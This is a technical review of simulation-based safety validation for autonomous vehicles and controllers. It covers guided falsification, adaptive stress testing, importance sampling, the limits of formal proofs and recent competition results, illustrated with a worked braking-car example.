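# Guided search for rare failures in autonomous-system testing, and whether formal proofs can narrow it

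## Why rare failures are hard to find, and what a proof covers

Safety validation checks whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or aircraft collision-avoidance software, behaves safely in the conditions where people will use it. Road tests are the final check, but they come late in the design process and can hurt people. Engineers have therefore come to rely on simulation, as Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes.

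A mature system fails so rarely that nearly every randomly chosen simulation ends without a failure. Testers mainly respond with guided search, which steers simulations toward danger, or formal verification, which replaces trials with a mathematical proof that a model of the system is safe in every case the proof covers. A search can stop before finding a failure that exists, and the model in a proof may differ from the real system. Whether combining the two methods works depends on some definitions and a little arithmetic.

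### Terms, and a braking car

The system under test is the vehicle, aircraft or controller whose failures the tester seeks. A scenario is one setting of everything the tester can vary, such as starting conditions, the behaviour of others, weather and sensor noise. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios under consideration, often with a probability for each. A simulator is a program that takes one scenario, lets the system under test act in it, and returns a record of the run.

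A specification states precisely what counts as a safe run. Testers often write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals behave over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A program can also use such a formula to compute a run's robustness, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it. The number's absolute value measures how far the run is from the boundary between the two.

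A simple example will recur from here on. A car travels at speed v, between 5 and 30 m/s, toward a stopped obstacle at distance d, between 10 and 150 m. It reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 0.5v metres, and braking to a standstill takes another v²/(2 × 6) = v²/12 metres. So the car stops in time if

d > 0.5v + v²/12.

The right-hand side is 13.3 m at 10 m/s, 43.3 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. A scenario here is a pair (v, d), and the scenario space is a rectangle. The specification is that the car never touches the obstacle. One can define robustness as the gap left when the car stops, which is 6.7 m for a car that starts 50 m away at 20 m/s.

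Two numbers describe a scenario in this example, but most real tests need far more. In those tests, a scenario is a sequence that specifies what each other driver does and what error each sensor makes at every time step. Corso and colleagues call this sequence a disturbance trajectory. With ten possible disturbances at each of twenty time steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, which is too many to run.

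### Three tasks for the tester

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification means finding any scenario whose run violates the specification. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the most probable failing scenario. Failure probability estimation means estimating the total probability of all failing scenarios, which is the failure rate.

Falsification is trivial in the braking example, since a car at 30 m/s will hit an obstacle 10 m away. The most likely failure is more useful to know. It might be a car at 14 m/s, roughly the speed of town traffic, that needs 23.3 m to stop and meets an obstacle at 20 m. To find the most likely failure or estimate the failure rate, the tester must know p(x), which describes how often each combination of speed and distance occurs on real roads. An error in p(x) affects both results.

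Which task matters depends on the industry. Corso told Stanford HAI that the most risk-averse industries, such as aviation, look for any way a system might fail, but that for a car in a city "you can always find some pathological situation". In the car's case, engineers learn rather little from a counterexample alone. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) similarly object that falsification does not account for how likely the crash is.

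All three tasks can treat the system under test as a black box that the tester can run but not look inside. As a result, they apply to vehicles whose software contains large neural networks, but they cannot normally establish that no failure exists.

### What random testing costs

The plain way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at random according to p(x), run them, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true rate is p, each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so the average over N runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). A small absolute error is no use when p itself is tiny. What matters is the error relative to p, which is √((1 − p)/(pN)). Setting this equal to a target ε and solving for N gives the sample size that Norden and colleagues (2019) derive in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*:

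N ≈ (1 − p)/(pε²).

For a failure rate of one in a million and a relative standard error of 10%, N is about 100 million runs. The relative error is close to one over the square root of the number of failures observed, so a 10% error requires about a hundred failures, each of which takes about a million runs to find. If one run takes ten seconds of computing, all of them take about 32 years on a single machine. Using many machines in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

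Even a fairly common failure takes many samples to measure precisely. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that measuring the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event with a target error of 1% takes ten million samples.

Suppose instead that the tester only wants an upper limit on the failure rate, and that all N runs end safely. If the true rate were p, the chance of N safe runs in a row would be (1 − p)^N. For large N, the largest p that keeps this chance at or above 5% is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most roughly 3/N. This rule is a special case, with zero failures and a 5% error probability, of the binomial bound that Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial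 Sets*.

To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million runs without a failure. Measuring the rate would take far more, about 100 million. But the system is likely to pass the three-million-run test only if its true rate is well below one in a million. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the system will pass only 5% of the time. If it is one in ten million, the system will pass about 74% of the time. A shorter campaign can mislead, because a million random runs will show no failure 37% of the time when the true rate is one in a million.

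The number of runs needed also depends on the inequality used. Corso and colleagues illustrate the zero-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages that does not account for the small variance of rare events. At the same 95% confidence, it limits the failure rate only to about 1.36/√N, so establishing a limit of one in a million would take nearly two trillion runs.

The 3/N rule holds only for independent runs drawn from p(x). A search that steers toward danger breaks this condition, so a thousand steered runs without a failure do not give a bound of 3/1000. One remedy is importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then reweights the results to estimate the true failure rate. For the other search methods, how confident a tester can be in a system's safety after finding no failures is an open problem, according to a Stanford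 AI Lab overview of the field.

### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a model has a specified property whenever stated assumptions hold. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) divides the inputs to a verifier, the software that does the proving, in nearly the same way. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property. It returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. The environment model contains most of the assumptions about conditions such as other traffic and weather.

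For the braking car, the model is motion at constant speed for 0.5 s followed by constant deceleration of 6 m/s². The property is that the car stops short of the obstacle. The assumptions are that the obstacle stays where it is, that the sensors detect it at distance d, and that the tyres and road can deliver the 6 m/s². The proof is the short calculation given earlier, which shows that the property holds for every pair (v, d) above the curve. These pairs form the proven region, the part of the scenario space that the guarantee covers. Simulations could not check them all, since there are infinitely many. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) contrasts simulation, which samples the parameter space, with proof, which covers all of it but only for a single property and with considerable effort.

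The guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from an obstacle, is in the proven region with 6.7 m to spare. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. If the road is dry but the camera recognises the obstacle half a second late, the car needs 53.3 m and hits it at 6.3 m/s. A car that starts 140 m away at the same speed stops in both cases, but the original proof doesn't show this. Someone would have to redo the calculation with the new numbers.

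Dietrich and colleagues ran such an experiment. They took a set of starting conditions from which a following car should be able to avoid the car ahead, calculated for braking at 8 m/s², and then simulated the cars with braking at 3 m/s². An estimated 0.845% of scenarios drawn uniformly from the supposedly safe set ended in a collision, based on 100 million runs. The failures occupied a small region near the edge of the set. The mismatch was chosen deliberately to imitate a modelling error, so the figure is not the crash rate of any real car. Still, one wrong constant produced a failure rate more than eight thousand times the one-in-a-million rate discussed above.

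Platzer (2019) writes in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a safety proof applies to the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate. The proofs in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) depend on the same condition. Both works recommend ModelPlex, a method that derives a monitor from the verified model. While the robot moves, the monitor compares sensor readings and motor commands with what the model allows, and it triggers a safe action such as stopping if they don't match. This helps a slow robot with room to stop, but it would not help the car on the slippery road, where the safe action is braking and the mismatch appears only after braking has begun.

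Another approach is to check the condition beforehand. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate step after the proof, in which engineers compare the conditions under which they proved a property with those they measure in an experiment. They carry the property over only if the two agree within stated tolerances.

It is hard even to write down the assumptions a proof needs for a whole vehicle in traffic. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant features of a rush-hour street, let alone model every behaviour in it. They add that an environment model broad enough to be safe would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, note that the number of possible states grows exponentially with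 the number of interacting components, and that the outputs of learned components are uncertain. They conclude that assurance needs both proof and testing. A guarantee is therefore likely to cover only some scenarios.

The scenarios a proof leaves open form the residual region. They are unproven, but not necessarily unsafe. Many proofs rest on reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach, and possibly some it can't. As *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) explains, such a method can prove safety but cannot disprove it. Even if the enlarged set touches the obstacle, the real car may not hit it.

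Cautious assumptions have a similar effect. An engineer who distrusts the figures for the braking car might prove safety for any reaction time up to 0.7 s and any deceleration of at least 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, this raises the distance required by the proof from 43.3 m to 54 m. Distances between the two are still safe for the car as described, but the proof no longer covers them. The engineer accepts this smaller proven region in exchange for a guarantee that still holds if the computer is somewhat slower or the road somewhat worse.

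### The proposal

Subtract the proven region from the scenario space. Then spend the whole search on the residual region.

The proposal has no clear originator, at least for autonomous systems, though several works come near it. The closest in wording is *RampoNN* (2025), on finding vulnerabilities in software that controls physical machines, which criticises earlier methods for lacking any way "to eliminate infeasible regions of the search space". It means regions that the software or the physics can never reach, rather than regions proven safe. *Quantiva*, a verification method for driving systems, divides the parameters of a traffic scenario into safe parts, with guarantees of varying strength, and unsafe parts with confirmed counterexamples. A later search could skip the safe parts, but the method produces the division as its result, not to prepare for such a search. The 2022 work on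 corroborative verification plans to use proofs to pick edge cases for simulation, which directs testers to the border of the proven region but does not tell them to skip the interior. O'Kelly and colleagues only call verification and rare-event simulation complementary.

The effort saved by excluding scenarios proved safe depends on how much of the scenario space the proof covers and how much of the search would otherwise have gone there. Excluding them can also hide failures if the set is wrongly marked as safe. In the car-following experiment by Dietrich and colleagues, every collision they counted lay inside the set that the calculation had marked as safe, so a tester who excluded that set would have missed them all.

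## Simulation experiments on searching for any failure

Random testing simulates scenarios already proved safe as often as they occur. Falsification uses the result of each simulation to choose the next scenario, so it tends to move away from safe scenarios even without a proof.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The tester writes the specification in signal temporal logic and limits the number of simulations. A program simulates one scenario, computes the run's robustness and passes the result to an optimiser. The optimiser uses all the runs so far to propose a new scenario that is predicted to have lower robustness. This repeats until a run's robustness drops below zero or the limit is reached.

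### Turning a formula into a number

A basic condition such as "speed > 20" has the robustness speed − 20, and "not" flips the sign. The remaining rules need only minimums and maximums:

- "A and B": the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B": the larger of the two values.
- "always A": the smallest value that A takes during the stated period.
- "eventually A": the largest value that A takes during the stated period.

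The robustness of a requirement with "and" is that of its least robust part, and the robustness of one with "always" is its lowest value over time. At every moment, the two aircraft in the earlier example must have a horizontal distance h above 500 feet or a vertical distance w above 100 feet. The robustness is therefore the smallest value over time of max(h − 500, w − 100). If the worst moment has h = 300 and w = 160, the robustness is max(−200, 60) = 60, so the run is safe by 60 feet of vertical distance. If w is 90 instead, the robustness is −10 and the run violates the requirement.

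For the braking car, the gap to the obstacle shrinks until the car stops, so the smallest gap is the final one. At 20 m/s, the final gap is 16.7 m for d = 60 m and 1.7 m for d = 45 m. These two runs are enough to direct an optimiser towards shorter distances, even without a model of the brakes. If it tries 40 m next, the robustness is −3.3 and the search ends after three simulations. This assumes that the simulator lets the car continue through the obstacle. If the simulator halts the run at first contact, every crash scores zero, and the tester needs another measure of severity, such as impact speed.

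### How the optimiser picks the next scenario

Simulated annealing keeps one current scenario and tries a random change to it. If robustness falls, the changed scenario becomes the current one. If robustness rises by Δ, the method still accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers during the search. For example, moving the obstacle from 45 m back to 50 m raises robustness by 5. The method accepts that step 61% of the time at T = 10 and less than 1% of the time at T = 1. Accepting such steps early lets the search leave a local minimum that contains no failure.

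Evolutionary search works on a population of scenarios. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe how each generation produces the next by mutation, which alters a scenario slightly, and crossover, which merges two. For example, a car at 25 m/s with 100 m to go and a car at 15 m/s with 30 m to go are both safe, with final gaps of 35.4 m and 3.8 m. Crossover can combine the speed of the first with the distance of the second, and the resulting car, at 25 m/s with 30 m to go, crashes. Evolutionary search can also handle choices that aren't numbers, such as the type of vehicle ahead. The related method CMA-ES draws its population from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches it toward the scenarios that scored lowest.

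Bayesian optimisation uses the runs so far to build a statistical model of robustness, usually a Gaussian process. For each untried scenario, the model gives a predicted robustness and a standard deviation. A common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest prediction minus, say, two standard deviations. A scenario with a prediction of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores 3, while one with a prediction of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 scores −4. The program runs the second, which looks safer on average but is much less certain. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. Elimelech and colleagues warn that the method rests on assumptions that people often choose for convenience, and that it can do much worse on specifications with many parts, whose robustness may not vary smoothly.

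Two established tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, run the falsification loop on models built in Simulink, a graphical program that many control engineers use. Breach offers several optimisers, and Zhang and colleagues found CMA-ES the best in their experience.

### When the number gives no direction

All of these methods need robustness to change when the scenario changes, but it can stay flat. If a specification records only whether the car touched the obstacle, stopping 50 m short scores the same as stopping 5 cm short, and the optimiser can only guess. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in driving tests. Hardly any scenarios cause a failure when the scenario generator is weak, and nearly all do when the driving software is weak, so in both cases the search has little to guide it.

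When signals have different scales, the larger one can also hide changes in the smaller. Zhang and colleagues use the rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. Equivalently, at every moment either the engine speed is at most 4,000 or the road speed is above 20, which gives max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). With the engine at 3,000 and the car at 30, the two parts are 1,000 and 10. The result is the larger part, so the car could slow almost to a halt without changing it. Changing only the engine's units, to revolutions per hour, would make the ratio between the parts 60 times larger.

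Their program avoids combining the two numbers by working on one part of the formula at a time. It chooses between the parts with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which favours the part that has done better so far but sometimes tries the other. A part's score is the fall in its robustness divided by the highest robustness so far, so the units cancel. Since a violation needs both parts to be false at the same moment, the program counts only the moments when the other part is already false. Its performance barely changed when the researchers rescaled signals by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and it also beat Breach on earlier benchmarks that suffer little from the scale problem.

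### The ARCH-COMP competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition between tools for testing and verifying systems that combine software with physical motion. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of its latest falsification round. The benchmarks include an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller, a neural network that positions a magnet, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser and a pacemaker, plus five synthetic models. Eight tools took part, and the organisers added uniform random search for comparison. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each.

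Using the competition's fixed input format, random search found a violation in all ten attempts for 15 of the 24 non-synthetic requirements, in some attempts for four, and in none for the other five. For one of the gear-shifting requirements, it needed 1.5 simulations on average. Most of these benchmarks are therefore too easy to show whether guidance helps.

One of those five requirements is that the car with the automatic transmission stays below a speed of 120 for its first 20 seconds. Random testing found no violation in ten attempts, which totaled 15,000 simulations. By the 3/N rule, at most 0.02% of the possible inputs violate the requirement, at 95% confidence, so random testing would need at least 5,000 simulations on average to find a violation. CRLFal, one of the new tools, found one every time, after 31 simulations on average, so guidance greatly reduced the number of simulations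 needed, at least for this requirement.

The table gives successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in the successful attempts in parentheses. A dash means no result.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
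| Fuel mixture settles after a throttle jump | 0 | 9 (242) | – | 10 (3) | 10 (1) | 10 (102) |
| Magnet settles near its target (looser tolerance) | 4 (358) | – | – | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |
| Spacing in a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 pulses in 10 s | 6 (576) | 10 (130) | – | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |

The organisers named no winner, and no column is best throughout. CRLFal has the strongest record where it competed, but it has no results for the fuel controller, the magnet or the pacemaker. It succeeded in every attempt on 15 of the 16 transmission and five-car requirements and in eight of ten attempts on the other, using at most 100 simulations per attempt. CRLFal trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. A monitor rewards the network at each time step according to how much the system's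 current behaviour contributes to a violation, instead of giving one score at the end of the run.

GLLMPro shows a large language model (GPT-5) the requirement and the robustness of earlier tests, then asks it to propose new inputs. In all ten attempts, the first simulation broke the speed limit of 120. The prompt kept the original signal names, and anyone who knows what "throttle" and "brake" mean would try full throttle with no brake. GPT-5's training data may also have included these long-published benchmarks. On the five-car spacing rule in the table, where the signal names are less of a hint, GLLMPro did worse than random search.

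ForeSee builds on Breach and addresses the scale problem by choosing which parts of the formula to try to violate. It never violated the pacemaker requirement, although random search did so in six attempts. Guidance can lead a search away from failures. ATheNA used a separate search target for each requirement, written after a study of the model. For the speed limit of 120, the target was high throttle and low brake, which was sensible, but the tool never found a violation.

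Some of these comparisons are uneven. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, shares a limit of 1,500 simulations across all of a model's requirements, and its results date from the 2025 round. The teams ran their tools on their own machines and tuned some of them for each requirement. The simulation counts also leave out the computation needed to choose each input, which may be considerable when a language model or neural network chooses it. However, Khandait checked the submitted inputs independently and found that some claimed violations could not be reproduced on the official models.

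No tool found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement that pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds. The requirement may always hold, or inputs that violate it may be too rare to find in 1,500 simulations. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, describe falsification as sound but not complete: a reported violation is real, at least in the simulator, but the search can miss faults.

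Only one entry was meant to give any further information when a search found no violation. Part-X, an optimiser within Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the input space into regions and estimates, at 95% confidence, what share of the space violates the requirement. Its estimates aren't reliable yet. For one gear-shifting requirement, it gave zero as both the lower and upper limits of that share, although it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same requirement, which suggests a share of a little over 1%.

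### Duplicates and unavoidable crashes

A competition attempt ends at its first violation, which suits a tester who wants to know whether a requirement can fail. A team improving a driving system wants many different failures. An optimiser is not rewarded for variety, so once it has found that a car crashes at 20 m/s from 40 m, it can report 39.9 m, 39.8 m and so on as further failures. Do and colleagues note that very different weaknesses can produce the same score, and that a search guided by outcomes alone may settle on a few kinds of failure that are easy to reach. It may also exploit quirks of the simulator.

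Many crashes are also not the software's fault. At 30 m/s the braking car covers 15 m while it reacts and 75 m while it brakes. If the obstacle is closer than 75 m, a driver with the same brakes and instant reactions would hit it too, unless there is room to swerve. The half-second delay explains only the crashes where the obstacle is between 75 m and 90 m away. An optimiser that keeps lowering robustness moves through this range and ends at 10 m, where the crash is worst and engineers learn least from it. Rerunning each crash with an idealised driver would separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones in this example, but it is much harder to say what an ideal driver would do in traffic.

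### Perturbing near misses

Foresee, a driving tester unrelated to the competition tool ForeSee, keeps scenarios realistic by starting from ordinary drives that almost went wrong. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) ran two neural-network driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, on 120 routes in the CARLA simulator. They excluded routes that already ended in a violation, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for TransFuser.

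After each safe drive, Foresee finds moments when another road user came close to the car or to its projected path, and ranks them by risk. It extracts a few seconds around each of the riskiest moments and restarts the simulation there. Then it makes four variants, either by swapping the nearest road user's model for a similar one or by giving the nearest vehicle a random steering angle.

The random baseline cut and altered the drives in the same way but picked the moments at random. A third method, SelfOracle, picked moments at which the camera images looked unusual to a neural network. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, the average numbers of collisions over three repetitions were:

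| Driving system | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| TransFuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |

Across both systems, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice, but most of that gain came from InterFuser. On TransFuser, the statistical effect was very small. A simpler ranking by closeness alone found 34 TransFuser collisions to Foresee's 28, but it required examining 384 moments instead of 179.

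For InterFuser, Naziri and Stocco also tried every second of every drive. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours. Foresee found about four times as many collisions per hour but missed about 60% of those the exhaustive search found, so a team with enough computers might still prefer the exhaustive search.

These totals count collisions, not distinct faults. Foresee sorts collisions into five types by what the car hit (an object, a pedestrian or another vehicle) and, for vehicles, from which side. On four further maps, 181 of 291 collisions were sideways impacts with other vehicles. Naziri and Stocco acknowledge that unrealistic changes could force any test to fail, and they describe their own changes as small. But the random steering angle can take any value in the simulator's range, so in some of the sideways impacts another car may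 have driven into the one under test.

### Counting root causes

*SafePlanner*, by Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), deals with duplicates more directly. They tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source system designed to drive without a human under set conditions. They first read its code to find which driving situations can follow one another, such as lane following and then a stop sign. Combining 30 of these transitions with various manoeuvres by one other vehicle gave 712 starting scenarios.

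An evolutionary search then mutated the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre. It scored each run by the average distance between the two vehicles, the average distance from the lane centre and the average angle to the lane, and carried the top scenarios into the next generation. A two-second near miss in a one-minute drive hardly changes these averages, whereas it determines the robustness score, which is a minimum over the whole run.

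The search ran 20,635 tests and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, defined as collisions, getting stuck or failing to complete the trip. Kim and colleagues grouped these into 156 cases and then, by hand, into 15 root causes, an average of about 35 failures per cause. Fourteen of the causes were previously unknown. Fifty of the failures involved a car that could not reach the lane it needed for a turn. The planner permits a lane change only if the lane centres are no more than 3.8 m apart (half of each 3.5 m lane plus a 0.3 m margin), and in the case the researchers traced, the distance was 3.88 m. The car stopped without reporting a reason. The researchers patched four of the causes, including this one, and the failures disappeared.

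In a separate comparison, SafePlanner and several reduced versions each ran for nine hours. Random testing, without the prepared scenarios or the scoring, found four distinct bugs, all in the first three hours. That was 40% of SafePlanner's total. Removing either the prepared scenarios or the evolutionary search reduced the number of bugs found by 30%, which suggests that knowing which situations to set up matters about as much as the search itself. The counts are small, so luck may explain part of the difference. Counting distinct bugs is still more useful than counting collisions, because a method can't improve its score by finding the same bug repeatedly.

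### Starting from real crashes

Crash records are another source of starting scenarios. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses reports of automated-vehicle crashes collected by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. Of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable description, and 235 involved only movements that the researchers could easily reproduce. They sorted these into 20 clusters by road type, vehicle movements, presence of a work zone and the wording of the description. A language model then wrote one scenario per cluster for the simulator MetaDrive. The system under test was a standard car-following rule, much simpler than a commercial driving system.

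Four of the 20 scenarios caused a collision without revision. For the other 16, the language model was given the smallest gap between the vehicles and revised the scenario once to reduce it. The gap shrank in 14 cases, for example from 22.8 m to 5.3 m, stayed the same in one and grew in another. This procedure is the falsification loop run for a single step, with a language model as the optimiser.

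Clustering is meant to prevent duplicates, but it groups the recorded crashes rather than the faults in the system under test. All four immediate collisions came from scenarios with a work zone, and the language model had added one of those work zones by mistake. Parashar and Fan observe that the driving rule reacts less to traffic cones than to vehicles and often hits the cones. The four collisions may therefore reflect a single weakness.

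The researchers also tried to exclude crashes that the other driver had caused by having the language model replace them with plausible alternatives. This didn't always work. In one replacement, the other car enters a junction against its signal and brakes sharply in the middle, and the automated car cannot fully avoid it. The study shows that a short list of tests based on crash records can expose a weakness, but without a random baseline, it doesn't show whether 20 randomly chosen scenarios would have done so as well.

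## Simulation experiments on likely failures and failure rates

In traffic scenarios, falsification can find a crash that almost never happens. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example in *Adaptive Stress Testing* of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment.

Giving the braking car an imperfect camera shows why probability matters. In this example, the car travels at 20 m/s, starts 50 m from the obstacle and normally stops with 6.7 m to spare. The camera takes a picture every 0.1 s and, until it first detects the obstacle, has an independent 0.1 probability of missing it in each picture. Each miss delays braking by 0.1 s and uses up 2 m. The car still stops 0.7 m from the obstacle after three misses but crashes after four, so the crash probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

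A search for the worst crash, scored by impact speed, ends with a run in which the camera misses the obstacle 20 times in a row and the car hits it at full speed. This run has a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It treats a run as a sequential decision problem in which a program, called an agent, tries to make the car fail. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the simulation, chooses a disturbance and receives a reward. In the example, the state is the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and whether the camera has detected the obstacle yet. The disturbance is whether the camera misses or detects the obstacle at that step.

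Lee and colleagues build the reward from three parts:

- At each step before the end, the agent receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance x that it chose in state s.
- If the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, the agent loses the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable failing run. Until the agent finds a failure, the miss distance guides its search, as robustness does in falsification.

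The agent looks for crashes only if the bonus is large enough. In the example, the reward is ln 0.1 = −2.3 for a miss and ln 0.9 = −0.1 for a detection. The most likely crash, four misses followed by a detection, totals −9.3 plus the bonus. A run with an immediate detection totals −0.1 − 6.7 = −6.8. If the bonus is below about 2.5, the agent does better by letting the car stop safely. With a bonus of 100, it first learns to cause a crash and then looks for more probable crashes.

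Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. Each iteration starts at the root and follows the branches. At a node s, the program picks the disturbance x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Here Q(s, x) is the average reward after the program chose x at this node, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s, x) is the number of times the program chose x there, and c is a constant. The second term favours disturbances with few trials. At a node with 100 visits, this term is 0.23c for a disturbance with 90 trials and 0.68c for one with 10. When the program reaches a new node, it completes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages along the whole path. If the disturbances are continuous, there are infinitely many options, so the program adds a new one only as visits to a node accumulate.

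Many simulators do not let a tester read or set their state. The aircraft collision-avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with hidden internal state. Their method only needs to control the random seed, the number that initialises a random number generator. At each step, the agent picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from p(x | s). The same seeds always produce the same run, so the list of seeds so far can represent the hidden state, and the program can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it. The simulator has to report only the probability of each step, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, however, so finding one good seed does not help find another.

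Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network that takes the state and outputs a disturbance, or a distribution to draw one from. Training adjusts the network to raise the total reward. Unlike a tree, the network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states. However, Corso and colleagues note that some training methods need very many simulations because they cannot reuse old runs. They also describe a version for hidden states, in which a network with a memory receives only the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance.

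### Stress-testing a commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods almost only on simple driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with Torc Robotics to apply adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation along the road is 1 m plus 2% of the distance. The researchers treated this curve as the largest error a sensor specification would allow, and did not measure a real sensor.

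Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, so by the 3/N rule the failure rate is at most about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. With a standard car-following rule, 40% of runs had a collision. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs.

The collisions found by stress testing were far from the most likely ones. The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative neural network on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the network on those and repeats. Only nine of its 300 test runs ended in a collision, but their average log-probability was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for stress testing, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density. The stress-testing collisions also tended to follow a single pattern, and the agent added errors to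 the right that were not needed to cause them.

The reward may explain part of this. In a preliminary comparison of settings, a penalty of 500 for ending safely led to collisions in 45% of runs, with an average log-probability of −2,465. A penalty of 10,000 led to collisions in 96% of runs, with an average log-probability of −5,360, although the results in between did not change steadily. With a large penalty, even a very improbable collision gives the agent a better reward than ending safely. Adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely failure, but a short search can end with a much less likely one.

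Four of the nine collisions from diffusion sampling would have required harder braking than the truck can deliver, but the planner could have avoided the other five. Each method draws errors from its own distribution, so neither 94.6% nor 3% is a failure rate, and a tester who wants the rate has to correct for that.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The failure rate is the sum of p(x) over all failing scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

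P(failure) = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x), summed over failing x.

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which a failing run has weight w = p(x)/q(x) and a safe run has weight zero. To estimate it, the tester draws N scenarios from q, adds up the weights and divides by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q gives every possible failing scenario some chance.

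In the camera example, suppose the tester raises the probability of a miss in each of the first four pictures from 0.1 to 0.7. About 24% of runs (0.7⁴) then crash, and each crash gets a weight of (0.1/0.7)⁴ = 1/2,401. In 1,000 runs, about 240 crash, so the estimated crash probability is (240/2,401)/1,000, or about one in 10,000. Its relative standard error is about 5.6%. Plain sampling would need about 3.2 million runs for the same precision.

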